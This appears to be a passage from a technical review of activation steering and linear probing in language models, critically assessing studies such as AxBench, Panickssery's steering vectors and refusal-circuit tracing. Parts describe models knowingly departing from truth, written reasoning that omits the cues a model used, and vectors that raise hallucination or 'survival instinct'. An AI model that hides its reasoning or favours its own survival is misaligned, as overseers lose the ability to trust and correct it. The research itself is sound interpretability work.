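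Much of Zou and colleagues' evidence comes from reading activations rather than steering them. They tested truthfulness directions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Selecting answers by the probability that LLaMA-2-Chat models gave them produced an average accuracy of 32 per cent. Selecting the answer whose activation had the highest projection onto a truthfulness direction raised this to between 57 and 61 per cent, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Zou and colleagues infer that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and often knowingly depart from it.

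That inference goes beyond the evidence. The results show that the models' activations contain information about which answer is correct, but an answer can be improbable because of its wording. The models averaged 47 per cent when asked to describe how truthful each answer was, so changing the question closed much of the gap without using a direction. *Representation Engineering* lists four kinds of evidence. A direction can correlate with a concept, change behaviour when added, impair behaviour when removed, or restore behaviour when a researcher puts it back after removing the concept completely. Most of its experiments are of the first two kinds, which mainly test whether a concept can be decoded and whether adding a direction is enough to change behaviour, rather than whether the model uses that direction.

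Marks and Tegmark compared reading and intervention directly. They estimated truth directions from statements about cities or the sizes of numbers. They gave LLaMA-2 models statements about the meanings of Spanish words and added each direction at the end of the statement, at a small group of layers rather than one. Their score expresses the effect as a fraction of the natural gap between true and false statements. If P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the false ones to 0.3, the score is (0.3 + 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.7.

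In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 at making false statements count as true and 0.97 at making true statements count as false. Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where difference of means scored 0.81 and 0.95 and logistic regression scored 0.61 and 1.00.

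The comparison is not quite even, because of how Marks and Tegmark scaled the vectors. They chose each vector's length so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same probe output as the average true statement. For the difference of means, this gives v. For any other direction, it gives the projection of v onto that direction, which is shorter than v. The probe direction (2, 0, 0.25) from the earlier example gives a vector of length 2.11, compared with 2.24 for v. A direction with a cosine of 0.3 with v would give a vector only three tenths as long as v. Logistic regression's lower score may therefore be partly due to its shorter vector.

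Marks and Tegmark's control direction complicates the result further. They built it from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. In the 13-billion-parameter model, its difference of means scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. They suggest this is because the true Spanish statements are nearly always the probable ones (r = 0.95). For their negated Spanish statements the correlation is −0.89, so repeating the intervention on those would separate truth from probability much better.

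*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible explanation of why models would represent truth in this way. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, recognising one as true helps to predict what follows. A one-layer toy model trained on such text first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false linearly.

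Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs where Turner and colleagues had used one, and tested seven behaviours on 50 held-out questions each. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the hallucination vector at layer 13 raised the average probability of the made-up answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. For survival instinct, adding the vector raised the corresponding probability from 0.35 to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.28. But adding the vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60. Researchers have also used single directions to study refusal.

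A written instruction to show the behaviour was sometimes weaker than the vector and sometimes stronger. The instruction did not increase hallucination (0.52), but it raised the preference for immediate rewards from 0.49 to 0.81, while the vector raised it to 0.66. Using both together gave the highest score for five of the seven behaviours.

Panickssery and colleagues built the vectors from answer letters, but the vectors also affected free text. In the smaller model, GPT-4's rating of how strongly the answers favoured immediate rewards rose from 1.65 to 4.38 out of 10. They tested for side effects with questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, reduced to two options each. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, and they describe the effect as not significant. But guessing would score 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination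 vector, which lowered the score most, removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

### Persona vectors

In the founding studies, people had to write or collect contrasting material for each concept. Chen and colleagues automated this for character traits in 2025 with their persona vectors method. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It produces two contrasting groups of activations and takes the difference between their means.

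A negative coefficient suppresses the trait. The textbook suggests using one when fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) has accidentally changed the model's character. Developers can also monitor the projection of the model's activations onto the vector without steering the model. Later researchers used the same method to build ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard model of human personality, and report that adding several combines their traits.

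Automation lets researchers study many traits with little effort, but the resulting vector depends on how the trait description is interpreted. If the automatically produced examples of a "confident" character are also longer and more formal, the vector will include length and formality. Using the vector to monitor a trait and using it to suppress the trait also need separate tests.

### AxBench: detection and steering compared

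*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the two abilities separately on the same 500 concepts. It used two Google chat models, Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

For detection, each method scored new passages for whether they contained the concept. Some difficult passages lacked the concept but used a related word in another sense. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

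To test steering, Wu and colleagues had the model answer ten ordinary instructions per concept at each of 14 steering strengths. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any of them gives zero. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five.

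| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that edits activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with small added matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
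| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component of pair differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component of positive texts | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Steering vector trained on example responses | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
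| Gradient attribution, two versions | 0.426 and 0.246 | not applicable |

How well a method detected a concept was a poor predictor of how well it steered the model. The probe and the difference of means were equally good detectors, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Choosing a sparse autoencoder feature by its detection score raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. This is expected from the algebra of reading and steering directions.

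The high detection scores need careful interpretation, because counting words reached 0.914 without using the model's activations. In a harder test, Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative passages per concept, so that only about 1 per cent of passages contained the concept. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that were correct with the share of positives found. The difference of means scored between 0.71 and 0.79 at the four layers, and word counts scored between 0.52 and 0.56. The activations therefore seem to hold more information about the concept than word counts do.

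Prompting steered the models best. For each concept, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction, which they placed before the user's request. On the smaller model, the trained direction ReFT-r1 came fairly close at layer 10, scoring 0.633 against 0.698 for prompting. On the larger model, prompting rose to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 reached only 0.630 and 0.401. Increasing a vector's strength always made the answers less relevant to the user's request, whichever method had produced the vector.

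These scores probably understate what a difference of means can do with well-matched texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples, and the negative ones were Gemma's answers to different instructions, so the difference of means includes the difference between the two models' writing styles. Wu and colleagues also formed pairs at random when they tested Zou and colleagues' method, although Zou and colleagues recommend pairs that differ only in the concept. Poor data cannot explain the whole ranking, however, because ReFT-r1 was trained on the same examples.

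The results also qualify Hewitt's preference for gradient training, because it produced both the best and the worst steering vectors in the table. ReFT-r1 is trained jointly on detection and steering. The other vector is trained only to make the example responses more probable, at a fixed strength. The benchmark then rescales that vector by a steering factor and by its largest activation in the detection data, which may take it far from the strength at which it worked.

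Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) also state in *Steer Like the LLM* that activation steering often does worse than prompting, and they design interventions that imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. Steering vectors still have the practical advantages of taking up no space in the prompt and being continuously adjustable in strength. *On representation steering* estimates that adding one to a typical 7-billion-parameter model increases computation by about 0.0002 per cent. For interpretability, doing worse than a prompt is not in itself a failure, because a vector tests one proposed direction while a prompt can work through everything the model does with language.

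### Controls that make a result informative

The simplest control is a random direction of the same length. If it changes the behaviour as much as the concept direction does, the effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from the concept. This test is fairly easy to pass, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A random vector mostly misses the high-variance directions, while a difference between any two groups of texts tends to lie along them. A stricter control computes a direction from the same texts with shuffled labels, or from an unrelated concept, and rescales it to the same length. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text is a control of this kind, and it revealed a problem that a random vector probably would not have.

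*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that even when a direction outperforms all its controls, other directions may also work.

Tests on unrelated tasks show whether a vector is selective if they use the same vector at the same strength as the main result. Turner and colleagues found almost no effect on factual questions when they tested the wedding vector in GPT-2-XL. This is little evidence that the love and hate vector is selective, and that vector made larger models' reviews noticeably less fluent.

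Held-out prompts help show whether a setting works beyond the prompts used to choose it. Panickssery and colleagues did not use their 50 test questions to compute the vector, but they did use them to find the best layer, so the effect they report at that layer may be slightly too high. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem for the steering strength by choosing it on one part of their instructions and testing it on the other. New questions in a familiar format are still an easy test. Marks and Tegmark ran a harder one by taking a direction from statements about cities and applying it to statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

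## Tests of what a working steering vector shows

A steering vector can outperform every control and still not be the direction the model uses for the concept. The controls test whether the effect depends on this particular vector, but not whether ordinary texts change the activations in the same way or whether later layers respond to the added vector as they do to the concept in a text. If the vector is the model's own representation, it should work on nearly every suitable input, and its effect should grow with the coefficient and combine predictably with those of other vectors. It should also work at the strengths and through the components that the model uses when nobody intervenes.

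### Consistency across inputs

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used the paired-answer method of Panickssery and colleagues to compute difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, each from 250 pairs. Braun added each vector at layer 13 while the model answered 500 new two-option questions, and measured the change in the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that did not. On average the vectors increased this difference, as intended, but it decreased on about a third of the questions. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

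Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours steer reliably. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's activation difference. If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their mean, (3, 0), and its cosine with each difference is 0.95. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is (1, 0) and the cosines fall to 0.32, so adding the vector reproduces little of either difference. Across the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

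Vector length may explain part of the relation between agreement and effect size. All four differences in the example are equally long, but the first mean is three times as long as the second. Braun added the raw mean with a coefficient of 1, so behaviours with low agreement tended to be steered with shorter vectors. Length is less likely to explain the backfiring, because a shorter vector should weaken the effect rather than reverse it.

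The second predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction, measured as the distance between their means divided by their typical spread. For behaviours that steer badly, the groups overlap along this direction. A trained classifier still separated them almost completely, but Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and plotted the same activations. With more coordinates than points, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two groups, including randomly labelled ones, so the result is little evidence that the concept is present and the difference of means misses it.

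Braun also computed vectors from seven types of training prompt, some with an explicit instruction or worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no type steered clearly better than the others. The vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Their results were much less correlated across individual questions, and for some combinations the correlation was negative. So vectors with similar average scores can help on different inputs.

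In this experiment, prompts with instructions produced differences that agreed far more in direction, probably because the same instruction appears in every pair, but the resulting vectors steered no better. Directional agreement therefore helps predict which behaviours are steerable when the prompt format stays the same, but raising it by rewriting the prompts doesn't make a behaviour more steerable.

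Braun concludes that a single added vector is too simple for many behaviours. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) respond to this line of research in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, arguing that a good vector often exists but takes a lot of compute to find. They point out that *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the workshop paper that preceded Braun's thesis, studied only one layer. A behaviour that seems hard to steer at layer 13 might be easy to steer at layer 20.

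Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and coefficient for 20 concepts in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each search had 50 trials, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 100. To measure search effort, they counted how many trials it took to reach 95 per cent of the best score found. This took 13.7 trials on average when they searched all layers, and 8.2 when they searched only the 15 layers with the highest directional agreement. The average best score barely changed. Restricting the search noticeably lowered the score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, and the largest drop was 10.8 points.

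Some concepts remained hard to steer, which Robertson and colleagues explain with *concept granularity*. They asked the model 100 questions under each of five pairs of contrasting prompts, which gave 500 activation differences per layer. Granularity is the average cosine between differences that share a question, divided by the average cosine between all differences. If both averages are 0.8, granularity is 1, and one direction works equally well for all questions. If the second average is only 0.4, granularity is 2. The differences for any one question then point in similar directions across prompt pairs, but the direction changes from question to question, so the overall mean is a compromise.

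Concepts with higher granularity tended to have slower searches (r = 0.44) and lower best scores (r = −0.46). Each correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The reported significance levels are consistent with 60 data points, but these are the same 20 concepts in three models, so the points are not independent. The second correlation also counts against the claim that search effort is the main obstacle. If high-granularity concepts still have lower best scores after a long search, a single direction seems to suit them less well, however long the search. High granularity is still a useful warning about representation, because when directions vary by question, their mean may be a direction that the model uses for none of the questions.

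Transfer to new settings is a harder test of consistency. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied whether models' written reasoning mentions the cues they use. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor or a grader's hint, and checked whether the reasoning written before the answer mentioned it. They then steered the models towards mentioning the cue.

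Steering worked reliably in only one of the three models, Gemma-3 12B. It raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, by 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and by 6 on a set of difficult science questions. The change was close to zero in the smaller Gemma-3 4B. Where steering worked, a vector built from one cue was about as effective on another cue as the vector built for that cue. Four ways of building the vector also gave similar results, including one that trained it on a single sentence about considering the hints in the problem.

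Successful transfer did not always coincide with similar vector directions, although it looks like evidence for one shared direction. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of the four cues do point in similar directions, with cosines from 0.49 to 0.82. The vector from the reasoning puzzles transferred well without aligning with the others, but it came from an early layer, so the low cosine may partly reflect rotation between layers. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets were moderately aligned even though steering had no consistent effect.

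Even when a vector transfers, what it represents remains uncertain. A vector that made the model notice the cue more would also make it mention the cue more. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by counting how often the model chose the option that the cue pointed to. On MMLU this share barely changed, from 32 to 35 per cent. Among those answers, the share whose reasoning left out the cue fell from 31 to 5 per cent. The vector therefore seems to affect what the model writes about the cue more than whether the model follows the cue. It could still be making the model comment more on the prompt in general, which would raise the same score without making the reasoning a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

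### Overlapping concepts as an explanation

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, try to explain why one vector can help on some inputs and backfire on others. They keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction, but drop the idealisation that independent concepts have perpendicular directions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so if a model has more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap.

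For any one text, Gao and colleagues define the axis of the cylinder as the difference between the text's current activation and one that would express the target concept fluently. This difference is a sum of contributions from many concepts, whose parts perpendicular to the axis cancel. An actual steering vector comes from other texts, so it deviates somewhat from the axis. Gao and colleagues summarise this deviation in a plane perpendicular to the axis. The deviation strengthens the target concept in some sectors of the plane and competing concepts in others.

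They argue that nobody can tell from the axis alone which sectors are favourable. Suppose a two-dimensional space holds three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A difference of (1, 1) could be one unit each of the first two concepts, or 1.41 units of the third. Two texts can therefore have the same difference made up of different concepts, and the same steering vector may help on one text and fail on the other.

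Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. In the first test, they gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each text's axis. The concept appeared only at higher coefficients, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher coefficients. In the second, they fitted a formula that predicts steering success from the angle between the vector and the axis, and found a single best setting for its exponents, as the hypothesis predicts. In the third, they compared pairs of texts and found that texts with similar differences did not start to show the concept at similar coefficients (r = −0.034).

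These results fit a cylinder, but they also fit other explanations. Any account in which concept directions overlap predicts the first result, because the perpendicular part of the steering vector contains some of the target concept. The formula in the second test has adjustable exponents, so a single peak is a weak prediction. The third result is the absence of a correlation, which noisy measurements would also produce. Gao and colleagues also mapped the cylinder for individual texts, but they defined its axis and plane as the three main directions of variation among optimised vectors, and almost any set of vectors has three such directions.

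The third result and Braun's finding that consistent differences predict reliable steering can both be right if the geometry predicts how often a vector will work but not which texts it will work on. Braun compared behaviours with one another, while Gao and colleagues compared texts within a behaviour.

### Scaling and addition

Hewitt tested the two conditions of the linear representation hypothesis, that scaling a vector changes the intensity of its concept and that adding vectors combines their concepts. He first trained one direction together with four coefficients. Each coefficient makes the vector steer the model towards its own task, such as writing negative responses, and not towards the other three. He then trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, while their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

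Ordinary network components can produce both patterns. Let ReLU(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let c be the coefficient. The combination

ReLU(c − 1) − 2 ReLU(c − 2) + ReLU(c − 3)

is 0 up to c = 1, rises to 1 at c = 2, and is 0 again from c = 3 onwards. Three hidden units are thus enough to respond to a direction only within one band of coefficients, and four such groups would give four bands. For the second pattern, take a unit that computes ReLU(x + y − 3). It gives 0 for the vector (2, 0) and 0 for (0, 2), but 1 for their sum. An MLP block has thousands of units, so a search by gradient descent has many such combinations to exploit.

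Normalisation is another reason to expect a vector's effect to change with its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* separates two effects of adding a vector: turning the activation towards the concept direction and changing the activation's length. Suppose the activation is (0, 10) and the concept direction is (1, 0). Adding 10 units and rescaling the result to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71), while adding 100 units and rescaling gives (0.995, 0.100). The tenfold increase raises the concept's component by only 40 per cent and shrinks the other component from 0.71 to 0.10. This alone would not produce four different tasks, but it means that a larger coefficient can intensify the concept proportionally only over a limited range.

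Hewitt trained his vectors for their effect on the output, so one could object that they are unnatural. He sees no reason to call differences of means more natural, since the mean of many high-dimensional activations is itself an odd object. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, and he allows that such a definition may exist.

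Steering a model towards a task at one coefficient doesn't show that the direction stands for that task, though this is a common inference. Hewitt's experiments refute it by showing that one direction can steer towards four tasks. They are less relevant to Olah's version of the hypothesis, which describes how a model builds activations from the features of a text. A model could add and scale its features over the range that texts produce and still respond erratically to vectors outside that range. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but he objects to the habit of relying on linearity in safety work, where an intervention may well push activations out of the usual range.

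A more decisive experiment would keep the activations within the natural range. A researcher could set the sentiment component to values measured on mildly, moderately and strongly positive reviews, and check whether the output changes steadily. If other behaviours also appeared, unnatural activations could not explain them.

### Dormant pathways

Patching an activation along one direction can give misleading results even when the new values come from real texts. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in which such a patch can change the output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text.

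Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for reviews that praise a film and −1 for reviews that criticise it, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, and a positive value there makes the verdict favourable. The second coordinate is 0 for every review, however, so the model reaches its verdicts another way. A researcher tests the direction u = (0.71, 0.71). The projection onto u is −0.71 for the critical review (−1, 0) and 0.71 for the praising review (1, 0). To give the critical review the same projection as the praising one, the researcher adds 1.41u, or (1, 1), which produces (0, 1). The second coordinate is now positive, so the verdict becomes favourable.

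Patching either coordinate alone changes nothing, because no layer uses the first and the second has the same value in both reviews. Patching along the diagonal direction u works only because it uses the variation in the first coordinate to change the second. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model uses u for sentiment, although it appears to. Both projections come from real reviews, but no review produces the activation (0, 1).

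Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind inside an MLP block of GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to name the person who receives an object. They had trained the direction to make the patch effective. The block's second matrix sends some directions to zero, so they could identify the part of the trained direction that has no effect on the output. When they removed that part and patched along the rest, most of the effect disappeared. They still accepted such patching in some cases, and gave an example from the same task of a direction they considered valid.

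Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that it also covers some intuitively correct explanations, so a test based on it can reject good ones. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Another difficulty is that a pathway may be dormant on one set of texts and active on another. If the second coordinate became positive in sarcastic reviews, the model would be using that pathway, and the researcher would have tested too narrow a sample.

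The example also shows an advantage of differences of means that Hewitt overlooks in the reply. The difference of means between the two reviews is (2, 0). The dormant coordinate is zero because any coordinate with the same average in both groups cancels. Steering with this vector has no effect in the example, which correctly indicates that the model doesn't use the first coordinate. A vector trained for its effect on the output would point along the dormant coordinate. A difference of means can still mislead, because a large multiple of it can push a later layer past a threshold that ordinary texts never reach.

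### Comparing the vector with what the model does itself

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) distinguishes edits that change a value the model goes on to compute with from edits that only favour a particular answer. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 3, and an edit changes it to 5. The model should then write 10 if the next instruction is to double the total, and 6 if the instruction is to add 1. A vector that only favours the answer "10" would pass the first test and fail the second.

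They first built a case in which the answer was known. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token that stated this bit, the researchers edited the activation at layer 12 within a 16-dimensional subspace, without changing the written token. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 and 91 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent for 16-dimensional edits elsewhere. When the researchers changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. This is strong evidence that the model uses the state encoded in the subspace, although it had been trained to write that state down explicitly, which is not true of most concepts.

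In one version of the task, they also tried a *function vector*, which averages the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to a task. It produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new cases, not far below the direct edit, so the two interventions would have looked much alike from the output alone. But the median cosine between the two changes was only 0.25, and at most 13 per cent of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the state.

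Shih and colleagues then tested ordinary models on two word tasks, with Qwen changing verbs from present to past tense and Llama translating English into Spanish. A correct prompt gave ten worked examples before the question. A shuffled prompt paired the examples with the wrong answers, so the examples no longer showed the task. The researchers tried to restore the right answer on shuffled prompts by changing the activation at the last token. As a reference, they copied that token's activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones. Because this includes the last layer, it reproduces the correct prompt's prediction, and its effect is defined as 1.

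| Change at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Other structured vectors, same length as the function vector | 0.612 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085, including a random vector |
| Random vector, same length as the function vector | 0.175 | within the range above |

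At full strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When shortened to the natural length of that difference, they had almost no effect. The model's own activation also had almost no effect, so the full-strength vectors did not work by restoring what the correct prompt produces at that point. In Qwen, the effect wasn't specific to the task, since another task's function vector worked at least as well at the same length. The other two structured vectors came from stretching the natural difference between the correct and shuffled prompts to the full-strength length.

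The result covers one task and one layer per model, both of which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The copied activation may have failed because, at that layer, the information about the task is still at the earlier tokens, where the examples are, and attention brings it to the last token only in later layers. In that case, the function vector supplies early and all at once what the model would have assembled gradually.

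A further test changed which output labels counted as correct. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them. Part of it stayed tied to the original words, which is reason to doubt that the vector carried only an abstract instruction to perform the task. The vectors' lengths also support Hewitt's doubts about naturalness. Shih and colleagues built their vectors by averaging, without gradient training, and still had to lengthen them far beyond the natural range to get an effect.

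### The components that carry the effect

The remaining test is to trace what happens after the vector is added. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, did this for refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they compared a difference-of-means vector with two kinds of trained vector, all added at the same layer. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

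They treated the model as a network of connections between its attention blocks, its MLP blocks and its output. For each connection, they estimated how much of the change in the output depends on the steered signal passing through it. The strongest connections form a *circuit*. They tested a circuit by steering the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. With the difference-of-means vector, about a tenth of the connections were enough to preserve 85 per cent of the effect on the logits, in these two models and in Qwen 3 8B.

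The circuits for the different vectors were nearly the same. Cheng and colleagues found that about 90 per cent or more of a smaller circuit for one vector lay within a larger circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of another, whereas random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10 per cent. So two steering vectors with a low cosine may still work the same way, which is consistent with the algebra of vectors that share an effect.

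An attention head computes scores that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and values that determine what it copies from them. When Cheng and colleagues held all the scores at their unsteered levels, steering performance fell by only about 9 per cent. Holding the values at their unsteered levels reduced it by 64 per cent. So the vector mainly changes what the heads copy and has little influence on which tokens they draw on. Removing the vector's direct contribution to the inputs of the MLP blocks reduced performance by about 45 per cent, so the effect also depends on those blocks.

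Apart from normalisation, a head computes its values with a fixed matrix, so the researchers could work out how each head transforms the steering vector without running any text. They then found the vocabulary words that each result most strongly promotes. One trained vector gave only meaningless fragments when translated directly, but after it had passed through individual heads, the words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". A vector's meaning for the model may therefore be visible only in what later layers compute from it. These examples were selected from each head's top 20 words, and only some heads gave consistent words for all the vectors.

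Shared circuits are better evidence that several vectors have a common mechanism than similar scores are. They don't show that the model refuses by that mechanism when nobody steers it, because Cheng and colleagues traced the difference between steered and unsteered runs, not between harmful and harmless requests. They also studied only one concept and compared its circuits with random ones, so some of the shared connections might carry any strong vector added at that layer. Comparing them with a circuit for an unrelated concept would test this.

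## Measurements that follow one concept through the layers

A simple way to follow a concept through a network is to train a separate probe at each layer and plot accuracy against depth. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio did this with linear classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2017). In *BERT rediscovers the classical NLP pipeline* (2019), Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick studied BERT, an early transformer from Google. Henry credits this work with showing that shallow layers encode surface features and grammar, while deeper layers encode meaning.

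### What an accuracy curve shows

Suppose probes for sentiment reach 55 per cent accuracy at layer 2, 80 per cent at layer 8 and 97 per cent from layer 14 onwards. These scores measure how well a probe of this kind can decode sentiment at each layer, not whether the model uses the information. The representation could also change after layer 14 without lowering the scores, because each layer's probe is trained separately. If sentiment lies along (1, 0) at layer 14 and along (0, 1) at layer 20, both probes can still score 97 per cent. Running the layer-14 probe on layer-20 activations would reveal the change.

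A flexible probe can also learn to do the task itself instead of detecting the model's answer. Suppose an early layer has one coordinate for whether a review contains "not" and another for whether its adjective is pleasant. "Delightful" and "not awful" are favourable, while "awful" and "not delightful" are unfavourable. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe fails. A probe with a small hidden layer can combine the two coordinates and classify all four phrases correctly. Its accuracy therefore rises at a layer where the model represents both features but has not yet combined them into a verdict.

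Linear probes are less prone to this, but their accuracy often reaches its maximum. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means on 17 concepts in six models, using 400 texts for training and 100 others for testing. Logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.998 and reached 1.0 in 67 per cent of cases. The difference of means averaged 0.965, and most of the gap came from 22 of the 102 combinations of concept and model. A curve that stays at 1.0 for most of the network can't show where a concept becomes more or less distinct. Henry's own measure has no upper limit and needs no training.

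### Separation curves and Concept Allocation Zones

The method comes from two linked papers. *The Concept Allocation Zone* divides a model's depth into regions for each concept, and *Geometric Evolution Maps* follows the concept's direction through those regions. Both are preprints by a single author, Henry, and have not been peer reviewed. The results below come from the second versions, which Henry revised heavily in August 2026.

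The separation score at a layer is the distance between the mean activations of texts with and without the concept, divided by the typical spread within the two groups:

S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

Here tr Σ is the trace of a group's covariance matrix, which is the sum of the group's variances over all coordinates. If the means are 3 apart and the traces are 4 and 5, the score is 3/√4.5 ≈ 1.41.

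Because the trace adds up the spread in every direction, groups with the same score can overlap by very different amounts. Suppose each group has a total variance of 4.5, all of it along the line between the two means. The groups overlap heavily, and the best dividing point classifies only about 76 per cent of texts correctly if the activations are normally distributed. If only 0.09 of the 4.5 lies along that line, the standard deviation there is 0.3 and the groups hardly overlap. The score is 1.41 in both cases. Henry acknowledges this weakness and treats the score as a convenient approximation.

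To divide the depth, Henry finds the peaks of the separation curve and puts a boundary at the lowest point, or saddle, between neighbouring peaks. Suppose the scores at the ten layers of a small model are

0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9

The peaks are at layers 2 and 7 and the saddle is at layer 4, counting from layer 0. The first region covers layers 0 to 4 and the second layers 5 to 9. The method ignores very small peaks, and it merges two regions if the dip between them is shallower than 3 per cent of the highest score.

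Each region is a Concept Allocation Zone. The method assigns every layer to a zone, so finding a zone is not evidence that the concept forms in a particular part of the network. In GPT-2-XL, the concept of causation has only one zone, which spans all 48 layers.

Zones also receive a score for how pronounced they are:

zone score = (prominence / mean separation) × (1 + relative coherence) × √(share of layers)

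Prominence is the peak's height above the higher of the two low points beside it. Coherence is the share of the activations' variance that lies along their main direction. Relative coherence is this share at the peak relative to the model's average, so it is 1 for a typical layer. In the example, the mean separation is 0.75 and the first peak rises 0.5 above the saddle. If coherence is typical, the first zone's score is (0.5/0.75) × 2 × √0.5 ≈ 0.94. The second peak is taller, but the curve falls only to 0.9 after it, so its prominence is 0.3 and its zone's score is 0.57.

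A concept's main zone can therefore be either the one with the tallest peak or the one with the highest zone score, and this choice changes the results. Henry predicted that different models would form concepts in a similar order of depth, and tested this on seven concepts in 29 models. The test used a rank correlation between each model's order and the average order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The median correlation was 0.05 when the main zone was the one with the highest zone score and 0.43 when it was the one with the tallest peak.

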